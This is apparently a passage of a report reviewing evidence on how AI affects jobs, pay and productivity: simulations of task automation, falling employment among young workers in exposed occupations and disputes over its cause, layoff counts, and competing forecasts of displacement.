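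In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) estimated how large such effects could be. They grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how each occupation divides its time among them. They then inferred people's skills from their pay and job changes in a US survey that began in 1979. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, their pay as an engineer indicates how well they code, and their pay as an economist then helps show how well they write. Freund and Mann then simulated what happens when language models automate the tasks most exposed to them, mainly information processing.

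In office and administrative jobs, automation hurts workers who chose the work because they were good at processing records. They move to their next-best occupation and take a large pay cut. People who are better at dealing with customers and coordinating others stay and earn more. Newcomers whose weak record-keeping had kept them out of these jobs gain the most. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, mostly because different people now do the jobs, so the average doesn't include the losses of those who left.

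The simulation assumes that a job's tasks stay together, but an employer could instead give Ben all the customers and lay Ana off. Specialising in customer contact may not protect workers either. Understanding other people was among the strongest abilities of the six AI systems that Prunty and colleagues tested. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) also show substantial falls in employment among young customer service workers.

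### Young workers in exposed occupations

The Stanford figures come from the payroll company ADP. The lab divides occupations into five groups by exposure, which measures how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employment has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed group and 2.0% in the least exposed. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed group and grown by 2.0% in the least exposed.

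In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the researchers behind this work followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees through June 2026. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Since

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81,

employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

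Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The falls in employment are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. Where people use it mainly to assist their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced workers.

The researchers don't claim that AI caused the gap. Young workers' employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree in each occupation reduces the gap to about nine points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduces it to eight, which is not statistically significant. Graduates may be struggling for some reason other than AI. But AI may affect graduates precisely because it is good at what they learned, in which case adjusting for degrees removes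 part of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

Trends in exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the same researchers reply that the gap had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and that it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They acknowledge that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

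Other researchers disagree about the cause or find no effect. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review includes a Danish study that found the same pattern by age, but no link to whether companies encouraged staff to use AI. Another study attributes the decline in junior hiring to remote work. The Budget Lab at Yale found little relationship between exposure and overall employment in the US government's monthly household survey, and a follow-up found no relationship after accounting for other differences between occupations. The Budget Lab's results are compatible with Stanford's, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample and hardly affect the total.

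Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same household survey to study young graduates. Unemployment among these graduates didn't jump in summer 2026 compared with earlier summers, and it didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result.

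However, unemployment figures can understate the problem, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates with the most exposed degrees was initially five percentage points lower and earnings 13% lower, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

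There is fairly good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter occupations exposed to AI, but much weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review by the think tank Brookings, describes claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

### Layoffs, pay and productivity

Layoff data show little sign of mass automation. Goldman counted 208,000 US corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In total, US employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026. Goldman's count excludes hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include layoffs with other causes. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that companies that hired too many people during and after the pandemic use AI as an excuse. Announced monthly layoffs attributed to AI peaked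 at 38,579 in May 2026 and fell to 1,265 by October.

The few people who lose their jobs to AI may fare badly. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. This is compatible with the Stanford results, which show that older workers in exposed jobs have mostly kept them.

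Wages have changed less than hiring. Goldman puts US wage growth at a subdued 3.5% or so, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers had adjusted employment more than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. Freund and Mann's predictions about pay may therefore take longer to show up, or employers may respond mainly by changing whom they hire.

The effect on productivity also looks small so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. In Feng's article, Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. Mihov accepts that AI has raised productivity in some fields, but doesn't think it explains national productivity growth in 2024 and 2025. By November, in *The AI Boom's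 Two Engines* (2026), Furman thought a small increase was beginning to appear but called the signs "debatable and not large".

Individual quarters are a poor guide to underlying productivity growth. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in late 2025, but *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a measure that grew only 0.2% over the year, after removing the effect of working people and machines harder.

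The time savings that workers report suggest a small effect on total output. About two in five workers in Epoch AI's July survey had used AI for work in the previous week. If two fifths of all workers saved 3% of their hours and used that time as productively as the rest, total output would rise by about 1.2%. Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, that is 0.3% a year, which would be hard to detect.

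### Three views of what comes next

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The strongest task-level evidence for broad automation on that timescale is how quickly models are improving. METR's time horizons for software have reached about a working week, Claude Fable 5.2 handled more than two thirds of ORGWorld's simulated days without a mistake, and Mertens and colleagues project success rates of around 90% on written tasks by 2030. But these tests mostly supply clear goals or written rules, which many real jobs lack. Amodei's prediction could still come true, since its five years run until 2030, though Fairlie and Wu note that even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had expected more displacement by now.

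According to Lichtenberg, Amodei has since suggested that if AI does 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. By the formula above, output per worker could then rise tenfold. For everyone to stay employed in the same work, customers would have to want ten times as much of it. That is plausible for software, because people might use far more of it if it were cheap, but not for payroll, because a company pays its staff a limited number of times a year.

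Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of that transformation will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI could speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to look for faster ways of testing drugs.

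At the task level, they point to a growing gap between how models perform on easily verified work and on open-ended work. In their own test, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Epoch's experience with charts and research designs is consistent with this. But these failures are evidence about what models can do, not about how slowly organisations change. The better evidence for their main claim is that three quarters of US businesses still don't use AI. New companies could weaken that claim, since a firm can start with ten people instead of reorganising a staff of thirty-five.

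Economists such as Freund and Mann expect AI to rearrange most jobs long before it eliminates them. This happened to weavers, who kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived but spent more of their time fixing and coordinating machines. The economists' task-level evidence is that a single category of task takes up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations, and models' results vary greatly between categories. Agents in the Remote Labor Index, for instance, did much better with text and code than with 3D models. Mihov gives the current example of radiology, where models can read scans but hospitals want more radiologists than before because each one can now handle more images.

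This view fits experienced workers better than beginners. A junior analyst may spend most of the week on summaries, tables and first drafts, which leaves little to rearrange. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and rose among experienced workers in occupations that rely on knowledge gained through practice. Beginners usually gain that practice by doing junior work. An employer that hands all of it to a model may save money for several years and then have nobody ready to replace its senior staff.
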